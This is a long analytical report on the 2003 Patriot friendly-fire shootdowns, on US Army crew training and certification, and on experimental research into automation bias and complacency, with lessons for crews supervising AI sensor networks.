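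The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and thought the volume of friendly air traffic helped explain the friendly-fire incidents. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, software that misclassified only one flight in 4,500 as a missile would have produced about as many false missiles as there were real ones. According to the British inquiry, the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with less attention to threats specific to Iraq or to identifying false alarms.

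### Separating the causes

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 | What could have removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria matched a descending aircraft | A missile label on a phantom or on the aircraft itself | Better software and narrower criteria |
| Interference | None reported | Probably created the false track | Changes to radars, their placing or their software |
| Identification | Failed IFF, no cockpit warning, missing codes | No specific fault reported | Repairs, in-flight checks, loaded codes |
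| Mode confusion | None reported | An order to get ready released automatic fire | A clearer control, or better knowledge of the modes |
| Command | Battery nearly cut off from its headquarters | Batteries and command post confirmed one another's error | Working radios and independent sources |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | No way to rehearse the false tracks | Different scenarios and deeper knowledge |

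Some of these causes long predated the war. Patriot's programmers had based its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, but the inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

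The command failure in the Tornado case was that the battery had too little contact with other units. The batteries that tracked the F/A-18 were in contact, but they spread a mistake among themselves, and each took the others' reports as confirmation. Crews that share one mesh picture can mislead one another in the same way.

The US Army's board of inquiry, whose classified report Hawley quotes in part, severely criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". The board said Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British inquiry used almost the same words and counted both the firing doctrine and the training among the causes.

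Crews were also out of practice at handling aircraft. Control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over each engagement, and wanted simulators to present "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". In a drill, the crew already knows that the track is hostile and only has to carry out the engagement steps. When a track displayed as a missile may be a friendly aircraft, the crew first has to decide whether to engage it.

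It is less clear whether the crews broke any rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in line with procedures and had not been negligent. In the F/A-18 case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command told the Washington Post that nobody would face discipline.

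### Does a poorly trained crew make a system fully automatic?

Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the shootdowns, traces them to decisions made long before 2003. Patriot's designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing whether people could do that job. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but trainers and the writers of procedures did not act on the results. After 1991 the Army shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. A crew that knows only the drills has no grounds for rejecting the computer's recommendations, so it approves them all, and the system is "de facto fully automated" whichever mode the crew has selected.

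Hawley was not a neutral judge, since he had warned the Army against the automatic mode for years. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also concluded that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The Tornado shootdown fits his argument well, because a person had to approve the shot and that requirement did not prevent it.

It is harder to say whether better training would have saved the Tornado. An expert crew would have faced the same silent transponder, missing codes and weak radio link, but it could have drawn on its knowledge of Iraq's weapons, and it could have waited. The inquiry believed that waiting would probably have exposed the mistake, but the crew could not have known that. If a real anti-radiation missile is approaching, a crew that waits may lose its radar and be killed. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement even with a poorly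 trained crew.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits the argument differently because in that case the batteries were in automatic mode. Training could have taught the tactical director what the order would do, though a control requiring consent for each shot would have made that knowledge less critical. No training could have stopped the interference or made the missile's seeker ignore a nearby aircraft.

Some of the best evidence for Hawley comes from the crews that did not fire. The day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. Riggs's sources say that it had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They had taken no new course since the shootdown, but learning that the system could show missiles that were not there was enough to change their decision.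 Distrust is also dangerous, because a crew that ignores every alarm will also ignore a real attack.

Scharre points out that once people realised Patriot was making mistakes, they took back control and halted its operation. A system that nobody could stop could have kept shooting at friendly aircraft whenever the conditions of the Tornado shootdown recurred. Hawley's claim is therefore convincing about a quick decision on a plausible track, but less so about the hours and days that follow.

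Training can give a crew reasons to doubt a track and practice in checking it, but it could not have supplied the radio link missing from the battery that shot down the Tornado, or given the battery under the false missile's path more time. Hawley himself doubts that training is a complete answer. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are poor at staying alert for long periods and then stepping in at short notice.

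### What a comparison with Aegis can prove

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy combat system on the Vincennes. Both can identify tracks automatically, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. Aegis crews can also switch on automatic rules for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks such as weather, one at a time or together.

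The services used these functions differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews in drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, which they could do by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human.

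Under the same manual, a crew that is short of time and does not receive the correct reply must assume that the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on much the same assumption. The Navy's more sceptical doctrine could lead to the same shot under time pressure.

The comparison does show that two services developed different habits with similar machines, so technology alone does not determine how much a crew relies on it. It also shows that disaster is possible with either set of habits.

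The comparison in the CSET study cannot show which approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues chose both cases because something went wrong, and they do not give the number of engagements or of friendly aircraft in range needed to calculate each service's error rate. The events took place 15 years apart, one aboard a ship in a gun battle and the others on land during an invasion. The Navy's record also extends beyond the Vincennes. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea in December 2024, the month after the CSET study appeared.

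### What the Army changed, and what it left

The first response came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew crews' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The Iraqis fired no more missiles that would have tested the rule. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

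The changes that followed included satellite radios for battalion command posts, better software for classifying and matching tracks, and revised tactics, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). With Weapon Safe on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Commanders had tried to get the same control by putting launchers on standby, but that turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

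Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school also ran a trial in which expert operators coached soldiers from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice (repeated work on hard cases with feedback). Hawley reports good results but gives no figures. Units could afterwards obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important.

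In 2016 Scharre wrote that the Army had corrected the problems in both the system and operator training. Hawley disagreed a year later, in a paper for the same think tank, the Center for a New American Security. He accepted that the Army now recognised that Patriot could be wrong, and called this perhaps the most important change. But he wrote that courses were not substantially longer, that most of the new material had been added to an old curriculum, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley's assessment carries more weight than Scharre's one-sentence footnote because he knew the programme from the inside and is specific about what remained undone, although neither offers measurements.

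Little public evidence has appeared since then. Kahn and colleagues base their 2024 account of Patriot largely on the Army's 2002 guidance, the Defense Science Board's review and Hawley's work, and they give no new data on how well crews detect a false track. Their study leaves open whether the Army has since corrected the shortcomings Hawley listed.

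## How Patriot crews are trained and certified

After the 2003 shootdowns, a US Army board criticised the limited training of Patriot crews, with a particular certificate in mind. In 2007, Hawley and Mares described how one battalion awarded this certificate, usually within six months of a soldier's arrival, and called the battalion's programme an excellent structure to build on. But a crew could earn the certificate without showing that it could cope with an ambiguous or false air picture.

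### Twelve tables in 270 days

The 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, divided its programme into 12 groups of tasks called tables. Soldiers worked through them in order, with deadlines counted from the day they joined the battalion. Each block ended with a simulated air battle, and instructors raised the difficulty along a numbered scale.

| Block | Deadline | Who trains | Main content | Final air battle |
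|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Tables I–IV) | 90 days | Individuals | Equipment, displays, procedures | Low intensity, level 5 |
| Intermediate (V–VIII) | 180 days | Crews | Planning a defence, moving by day, air battles | Medium intensity, level 11 |
| Advanced (IX–XII) | 270 days | Crews | The same at higher difficulty, moving by night | High intensity, level 16 |
| Sustainment | Rest of the posting | Both | Refresher training, reading, tactical seminars | None specified |

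A sergeant who joins the battalion to become a tactical control assistant learns in Table I to set up the equipment, start it and recognise its faults. Table II covers switches, screen symbols and the drill for getting ready to fire. Table III adds the unit's procedures, including when to stop and repair a fault and when to keep fighting with it. It also includes the first air battles, at levels 1 to 4. Table IV is the individual test.

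From Table V, the sergeant trains with a crew. They plan a defence, fight at levels 6 to 9, move the unit and set it up again, rehearse everything, and take the crew test in Table VIII. Tables IX to XII repeat the cycle at higher levels.

A sample progress form from 1994 illustrates the pace of training. The soldier on it passed Table IV after 67 days, Table VIII (the crew certificate) after 159 and Table XII (the advanced certificate) after 203, only 44 days later. The soldier may not be real.

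The battalion's task list gives the same seven tasks in the same words for both tests, Tables VIII and XII, so the extra difficulty came from the scenarios and conditions. The air-battle tasks were to conduct operations "against hostile aircraft" and against ballistic missiles. Soldiers also learned to handle equipment faults and misfires, but no listed task required them to notice when the computer had mislabelled a track. A scenario writer could have put such a track into any of the battles, but a crew could meet the written requirements without seeing one.

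### Why trainers called it a "learners permit"

When Hawley's team interviewed people who worked with Patriot, many said the Table VIII certificate amounted to a "learners permit". A certified crew could handle a battle in which things were what they appeared to be, but it might struggle with a difficult or ambiguous one. Hawley and Mares therefore distinguish a certified crew from a qualified one. A certification date does not show that a crew can exercise judgement, though commanders may need it to report how many crews are ready.

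Trainers had similar doubts about new soldiers. Graduates of the Army's initial Patriot course supposedly met the Table IV standard already, but unit trainers generally did not think so.

Part of the problem was that instructors scored each task separately as "go" or "no go". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out that a trainee could pass every task in sequence and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle. Separate checks suit a job with a fixed order, such as setting up a launcher. In an air battle, operators choose their next action based on what they see, and several sequences can lead to the same good result. Hawley and colleagues wanted instructors to judge crews on whole scenarios of known difficulty.

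### From routine to adaptive expertise

Hawley and Mares divide training into two stages. The first develops routine expertise, which is reliable performance in familiar, unambiguous situations. A crew at Table VIII has roughly this level of expertise. The second develops adaptive expertise, which is the ability to notice that a situation is not routine and work out what to do. The distinction rests on a theory of how experts decide under time pressure.

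The psychologist Gary Klein describes how experts decide in an account called recognition-primed decision-making. They notice cues, recognise a pattern they have met before and recall what they did about it. They then imagine how that action would play out and, if it seems likely to work, they act. Klein found that when time is short, experts seldom use the textbook method, in which a commander lists the options, scores each against weighted criteria and picks the highest total.

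A control officer might see a fast track descending towards the battery and recognise the pattern of an attacking missile, to which the familiar response is to fire. Before firing, an expert might predict what the track should do next and check whether it does. A missile will keep coming, while an aircraft returning to base should turn or level off. Making this prediction requires a mental model, an understanding of how the system and the objects on its screen behave. An operator who has learned only the drill knows the pattern and the response, but cannot predict what the track will do if it is not a missile.

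Klein's account also implies that people recognise patterns just as quickly when the cues are false, a danger that Hawley and Mares do not discuss at length. If the mesh fails without warning, it can produce exactly the cues that an experienced crew associates with an attack, so experience of real attacks may make the crew more confident in its mistake. The crew also needs experience of bad data, such as a track that appears with no history or an object that does not move like its supposed type.

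For the adaptive stage, Hawley and Mares recommend increasingly unfamiliar scenarios with immediate feedback, over a long period and preferably with the same crew. They warn that adding the false tracks of 2003 to the syllabus is not enough. After enough repetition, an abnormal event becomes one more fault with a known answer. The surprises have to vary so that crews learn to notice that something is wrong before they know what it is.

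Researchers differ on when to introduce surprises in training. Hawley and Mares want crews to master the basics first. Klein and Linda Pierce, whose work Hawley and colleagues cite, attribute crews' rigidity partly to training that progresses in easy steps and protects trainees from mistakes. They coined "experiosclerosis" for crews that think they are experts because they are good at routines. The two positions are compatible if instructors let trainees make mistakes early and continue training beyond routine proficiency. But Hawley and Mares based their scheme on earlier research and observation, and did not test it against a course that introduced ambiguity from the start.

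### Debriefs, teamwork and leaders

Crews learn little from difficult scenarios if nobody explains the results. In the debrief, called an after-action review, a crew learns what it did right or wrong, and why. Hawley and Mares stress the reasons, since a crew that spared a friendly aircraft only because it was slow to react may repeat the delay when the next track is a real missile. A useful review examines what evidence the crew had, how the crew interpreted it and when it could have checked.

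Much unit training did not provide this feedback. Hawley and colleagues saw crews running through scenarios without close supervision, and used the term "free play" for this. They wanted deliberate practice instead, under instructors who had recent experience of the job and could teach, since a good operator is not always a good teacher.

To improve teamwork, Hawley and Mares suggest adapting crew resource management, which airlines developed to train crews to use all the people, information and equipment available. It covers planning, dividing up tasks, situation awareness, coordination, communication, risk and tactics. Much of this overlaps with the Navy's team methods after the Vincennes. In a 1995 Army study of attack-helicopter crews, coordination training worked as well as keeping the same people together. That could be valuable in a Patriot battalion, where people change jobs often.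 But a helicopter crew shares one aircraft and one view of the ground, while a Patriot crew has to coordinate with other batteries and a headquarters it cannot see.

The crew's leader also has to teach. Hawley and Mares, following the psychologist Steve Kozlowski, want leaders to make sure everyone understands how the jobs depend on one another, to let people shift roles as conditions change, and to get the crew to learn from its own performance. If the mesh fails, the leader may have to move someone from a screen to a radio or a lookout post within seconds, and a crew that has never changed roles in training will be slow to do it.

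### How long should training take?

Hawley and colleagues compared the Army's training times with those of Israeli Patriot units and US en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports.

| Job | Minimum preparation | How it is divided |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | 4 months of Patriot instruction, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
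| Israeli Patriot control officer | 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit |
| US en route controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

Future Israeli control officers started as assistants. After a four-month course, they observed in the control station and did other duties for four months to a year, then took two more months of training. The best sergeants went on to seven months of officer training, followed by a year as junior control officers. During that year they practised extensively on simulators but did not serve on live alert crews. They then studied tactics for two months. A crew on alert consisted of three officers, who had to pass periodic practical examinations and lost their alert status if they failed.

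Air traffic controllers had a similar apprenticeship. At the academy, two instructors worked with each student, one coaching and the other checking skills. A controller who later moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship there, although experienced controllers could finish it faster.

Hawley and Mares compare these periods with the battalion's 270 days, which exaggerates the gap. The 270 days began when a soldier reached the unit, after four or five months of school, so a US soldier reached Table XII about 13 months into Patriot training. The eight or nine months in the table are a fairer comparison, because US soldiers could take a seat on a crew by then. Even so, some of the Israeli time went on general officer training and ordinary duties. A controller also handles live traffic every day, whereas a Patriot crew may never see a hostile missile during a posting.

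The argument for longer training relies heavily on a rule from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who said a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert. Reaching that total in two years would take 48 hours a week with no holidays. The Israeli path of 31 months would come to about 5,400 hours at 40 hours a week, but only if every working hour counted as practice. Hawley and colleagues say that skill comes only from supervised practice with feedback, not from mere experience, so the two foreign and civilian examples do not show that anyone completed 5,000 hours of such practice.

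Hawley and colleagues cite other researchers who put the figure at 10,000 hours, and concede that it depends on the definition of an expert. Because the figure can double with the definition, it is no basis for setting the length of a course. They also give no error rates for US crews, Israeli crews or controllers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the additional months helped. It does make four months of practice in a unit look short for such a difficult job. For a crew with a mesh, what they practise matters at least as much as how long they practise, since 5,000 hours with a system that is always right would mostly teach them to trust it.

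The initial course for control assistants has hardly grown. It lasted 19 weeks in 2006, with more than half of that time spent on maintenance. The U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019) lists it at almost 20 weeks. In *Ready to Fight Tonight*, Brigadier General Brian Gibson, the head of the air defence school, reported that the school had spent a year making its courses for officers, warrant officers and sergeants more rigorous, following a new training strategy in 2018. His statement does not measure how well crews perform.

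The Army planned to open a new air-defence specialty, 14W, to recruits in October 2026. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) describes it as a merger of the existing Patriot jobs. But Task & Purpose quotes an official as saying that those jobs will stay, with slightly fewer soldiers, while some of their junior members move to 14W. If specialists take over more of the repairs, the school could give operators more time in simulated air battles.

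### What crews considered their worst problems

Army-sponsored researchers later asked Patriot soldiers what made supervisory control difficult. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 people. Fifteen were operators with an average of 2.9 years on Patriot, and most of the others were trainers and evaluators with at least ten years. Each person sorted eight cards, each describing one problem, by how much that problem could harm a mission. The published scores cover 26 of the 29 people and use a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 8 (most harmful).

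| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one thing and ignoring the rest) | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
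| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| "Double-hatting" (one operator managing settings and fire control) | 2.8 |

The low score for automation bias is surprising, given that crews had shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting the computer. Most soldiers said instructors had warned them so often about automation bias in firing decisions that they would not simply accept the computer's recommendation. More experienced soldiers thought operators could still rely on the machine too much in other ways. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, were more worried about overreliance than the other groups, though the groups were too small for a statistical test.

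Crews may underrate the problem of accepting labels without checking them, because they seldom find out that they do it. When a label is correct, an operator who accepts it unchecked gets the same result as one who checks it, so neither learns which habit they have unless an exercise includes wrong labels. People may also find it easier to admit to gaps in their technical knowledge than to uncritical thinking.

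But the ranking may be partly reasonable. The soldiers were comparing problems with one another, so a low score does not mean they considered automation bias harmless, and at least one ranked it worst. The problems also overlap. An operator who does not know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to question what the radar shows. Drzymala and colleagues concluded that missing knowledge can cause automation bias, so the soldiers may have ranked a cause at the top of the list and one of its effects near the bottom.

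From the interviews and earlier research, Drzymala and colleagues drew up seven recommendations, in no order of priority:

- Develop standard measures of supervisory control skills, to use alongside outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed a missile or spared a friendly aircraft.
- Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, including its limitations, and not only which controls to use.
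- Help them form an early mental model of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together.
- Have teams work through the indirect, "third and fourth order" effects of their actions in scenario discussions away from the equipment.
- Teach crew resource management before air-battle exercises, so that new crews do not have to discover how to work together by trial and error.
- Show crews which data and messages support situation awareness, where they come from and how people share them.
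- Cross-train soldiers in one another's roles before deployment.

The team did not test whether any of these recommendations improved performance. The one on measures may be the most useful to start with, because without it a battalion could not tell whether the other six had worked.

### Long, quiet watches

Drzymala and colleagues also identified vigilance as a key skill, which they describe as staying attentive to a task for a long time, noticing a change and responding to it. Soldiers need long periods of monitoring to practise it but rarely get them until they deploy, when a watch can last 12 to 24 hours. A simulated air battle at home is a poor substitute because the crew knows that an attack is coming.

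Instructors could run a quiet 12-hour watch in a simulator and insert one false track near the end. This would occupy a crew, a simulator and several staff for a whole day to observe a single response. It might also do more to reveal the problem than to fix it, and shorter turns at the screen may help more than extra practice.

The experienced soldiers in the study also linked automation bias to fading vigilance during long watches. A crew that questions every track in a busy one-hour exercise may still accept a false one late in a quiet night. Crews earn their certificates in busy exercises, which give little indication of how they will perform on such a night.

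### What to practise for degraded mode

These programmes and interviews suggest how crews with an AI sensor mesh could divide their practice, although nobody has tested the whole arrangement. Individual skills come first, because a crew cannot share out work that none of its members can do.

| Failure | What each person practises | What the whole crew practises |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Searching a sector and judging a track from its speed, height, course and IFF replies | Dividing up the sky, reporting tracks by voice, taking over one another's jobs |
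| Partial loss of coverage | Knowing what each sensor should detect and noticing an area that is too quiet | Asking other units what they see and covering the gap |
| Late data | Reading time stamps and estimating an aircraft's present position | Stating the age of each report and deciding whether it is recent enough to act on |
| Plausible but wrong output | Predicting how the object should behave and looking for a mismatch | Finding a source outside the mesh and allowing anyone to call for a check |

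The interviews support several of these entries. Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that track identification became difficult when operators did not understand how different objects move, when the main communications link failed, or when several tasks arrived at once. Crews should therefore practise handling failures in combination. A crew that can identify a track by voice radio in a calm exercise may not manage it while dealing with a system fault and a new order.

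It is unclear whether recruits should learn the manual skills before they use the mesh. Hawley and colleagues left this question open for research, but gave reasons to think that beginners learn poorly on automated equipment. Software that filters information hides the cues from which a beginner would learn to recognise patterns, and people who start by passively receiving its output may never learn to search for information themselves. A simulator that can switch the mesh off, or show the separate sensor reports behind a track, would let recruits start with the raw evidence.

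Crews also need to know when to trust the mesh. General warnings that it can be wrong are of little use to someone with 20 seconds to decide. Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching situation-specific trust, which means learning when automation is dependable and when it is not. An acoustic sensor, for example, might be unreliable in high wind. Developers would have to test the system to its limits and tell crews frankly what they found. Bakx adds that operators should learn how data quality affects results and how to recognise when they trust the system too much or too little. Exercises therefore have to include both false tracks and real attacks that look false, and instructors have to count both the false tracks accepted and the real attacks dismissed. Hawley and colleagues doubted whether even well-prepared operators could make these distinctions reliably in combat.

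### Training for IBCS

The US Army is already moving Patriot crews to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that raises some of the same problems. It joins sensors and launchers that used to belong to separate batteries, so a crew can use data from any connected sensor to fire the most suitable weapon. The Army intends to give it to all Patriot battalions and later to short-range units.

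Before the sensor mesh arrived, Army Research Institute psychologists and their contractors warned that switching to it could overwhelm decision-makers. In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) expected soldiers to watch a larger area and to work with a mixture of old and new equipment during a long transition. They also traced weaknesses in Patriot training to the way the Army designs courses. Analysts break a mission down into jobs, tasks and steps, and so identify which tasks people must coordinate but not how. Cobb and colleagues proposed also analysing teamwork and what experts know.

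Public accounts from 2025 describe how the Army introduced soldiers to IBCS but give little detail on how it trains them to fight with it. Skelley (2025), in *Center supports battle command system from lab to field*, reports that soldiers from units in Europe and South Korea visited an Army engineering centre in Alabama to become familiar with the system and meet the support specialists who would be embedded with them. The Army wanted specialists on hand because it was speeding up deliveries overseas. Patriot soldiers had ranked understanding the system as their greatest difficulty, and the specialists could help with that. But a crew that leaves this knowledge to specialists may lack it when a fault appears during a night watch. Skelley does not give a course length or mention practice with failures.

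Soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery, used IBCS to destroy two manoeuvring cruise missiles, with one interceptor each, in a test on 2 October 2025. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes the setting as a "contested environment" but does not report whether the crew lost any sensors or had to reject a false track. The test is good evidence that a trained crew can fight with the network, but it does not show how well the crew would fight without it.

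IBCS may also make it more important for crews to be able to work independently. General James Mingus says in the U.S. Army's *Army to bolster Patriot fleet with additional battalions* that IBCS and a new radar could make 15 battalions as useful as about 30, because units could split up and disperse instead of deploying as whole batteries. Smaller groups would then work farther from their most experienced colleagues, and a group that lost its connection would have to rely on its own members' skills.

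### What Pentagon policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, including defensive systems that people supervise. Under the directive, the armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes, and must review that training periodically. The directive does not specify a number of training hours, a refresher interval or a test in which a crew must reject a false track. Each service decides how much training is adequate, as the Army did when it accepted Table VIII as the standard for a Patriot crew.

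## Experiments on training people with automation that fails

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have staged automation failures in laboratories to see who notices them and whether training helps. People who experience failures in training check the automation more and catch more of its errors, but mostly the kinds they have already seen. A crew that will work with an AI sensor mesh therefore needs practice with several kinds of failure, at unpredictable times.

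Training might lead a crew to check the mesh more, to detect a silent failure, or to decide well after detecting one. Improving one does not guarantee improving the others. An operator can look at the right read-out and miss the contradiction, or realise that a label is false and still not know what is in the air. The participants in these experiments were students, pilots, doctors, cadets and members of the public, and none worked with a sensor mesh. The results are useful for designing a crew's training, but not for predicting how much the crew would gain.

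### Steady automation and lapses of attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected some malfunctions and missed others, which the participants were supposed to catch. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout four 30-minute sessions for some participants, and switched between a low and a high share every ten minutes for the rest.

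After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Psychologists call this complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

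A fair test should therefore give the crew other work to do when the mesh fails, because operators who only have to look for errors would seem more watchful than they are. Very quiet exercises are also useful, because Patriot soldiers reported that their attention faded during watches of 12 hours or more, far longer than these sessions.

The experiment also gives a reason to avoid a regular pattern of faults. If every exercise contains exactly one fault, a crew can relax after finding it. But Parasuraman and colleagues varied the automation while people were working with it, and did not test whether people who train with a changeable system later watch a steady one more closely.

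### What people learn from meeting a failure

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training directly. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. The students also had two small side tasks.

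All the students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for three 20-minute periods, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of the ten faults for the other, and the experimenter gave feedback after each period so that nobody overlooked the misses.

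The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| Result | Warned about failures | Warned, and met two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute when nothing seemed wrong | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
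| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Students who accepted the false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice with missed faults made students check more and helped them detect the first missed fault, but it did not make them less likely to accept a false diagnosis. The groups were very small (18 per cent is two people out of 11), but the difference at the first missed fault was statistically significant.

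The warning alone gave little protection. Four-fifths of the students who had received only a warning overlooked the first fault that the automation missed. They did almost as well as the other students on the second, apparently because they had learned from the first failure. An air-defence crew should experience its first such failure in a simulator.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that produced the opposite pattern. During training, the aid detected the faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them. Afterwards, people who had experienced false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that false diagnoses might occur, but they did not check more when the aid reported nothing wrong.

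In another experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system. For one group the system was fully reliable, for another it sometimes missed faults, and for a third it detected faults but misdiagnosed some of them. A week later, everyone worked with the system for three hours, during which it missed one fault and misdiagnosed another. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept the misdiagnosis. Overall, participants made far more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. The groups began the test with different levels of trust in the system, but those differences disappeared as they worked.

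For a crew with a mesh, a missed fault is like an aircraft that never appears on the screen, and a false diagnosis like an aircraft with the wrong label. A crew that practises only with missing tracks may search the sky more carefully but still believe a false label. In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the danger came from a track that the system displayed as a missile, so practice with missing tracks would have prepared the crews poorly.

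Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every automated function. A mesh's functions can fail separately, and the experiments give no reason to expect that practising with failures of one will prepare a crew for failures of the others.

### Checking without noticing

People who check more readings do not always notice what is wrong. Among the students who accepted the false diagnosis, about 80 per cent had not checked some of the readings they needed to expose the error. The other 20 per cent had checked all of them and still followed the advice.

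Students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked more thoroughly during the nine earlier faults, looking at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. This is a correlation, so more capable students may have both checked more and understood more of what they saw.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people come to accept bad advice from an automated aid. Some do not check enough, some see information that contradicts the aid but discount it, and some look at the contradictory information without taking it in.

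Operators can accept a false label for different reasons, and each calls for different feedback. If an operator accepted the label without opening the track's details, the instructor can teach a habit of checking. An operator who opened the details but explained away an impossible speed needs to practise weighing conflicting evidence. An operator who looked at the speed but cannot remember it may have been overloaded, or may have opened the details only because the procedure required it. The last two operators would get full marks on a score that records only whether the crew checked.

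According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts and novices, both individually and in teams. The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The Berlin experiments are consistent with this, because staged failures reduced some errors but not others. Instructors can aim to make such errors rarer, but trained crews will still make some.

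### From noticing a problem to solving it

Some of the best evidence on what people do after they notice a failure comes from pilots. Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 airline pilots in a simulator to fly a light twin-engined aeroplane that most of them did not know well (described in PsyPost, 2018). All the pilots practised the same engine and rudder failures over 14 runs.

Instructors told ten of the pilots which failure to expect and how to respond, and these pilots repeated each exercise several times before moving to the next. For the other ten, the type of failure changed every two runs, and its timing, the wind and the affected side also varied. Before each change, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and they learned what it was after the first of the two runs.

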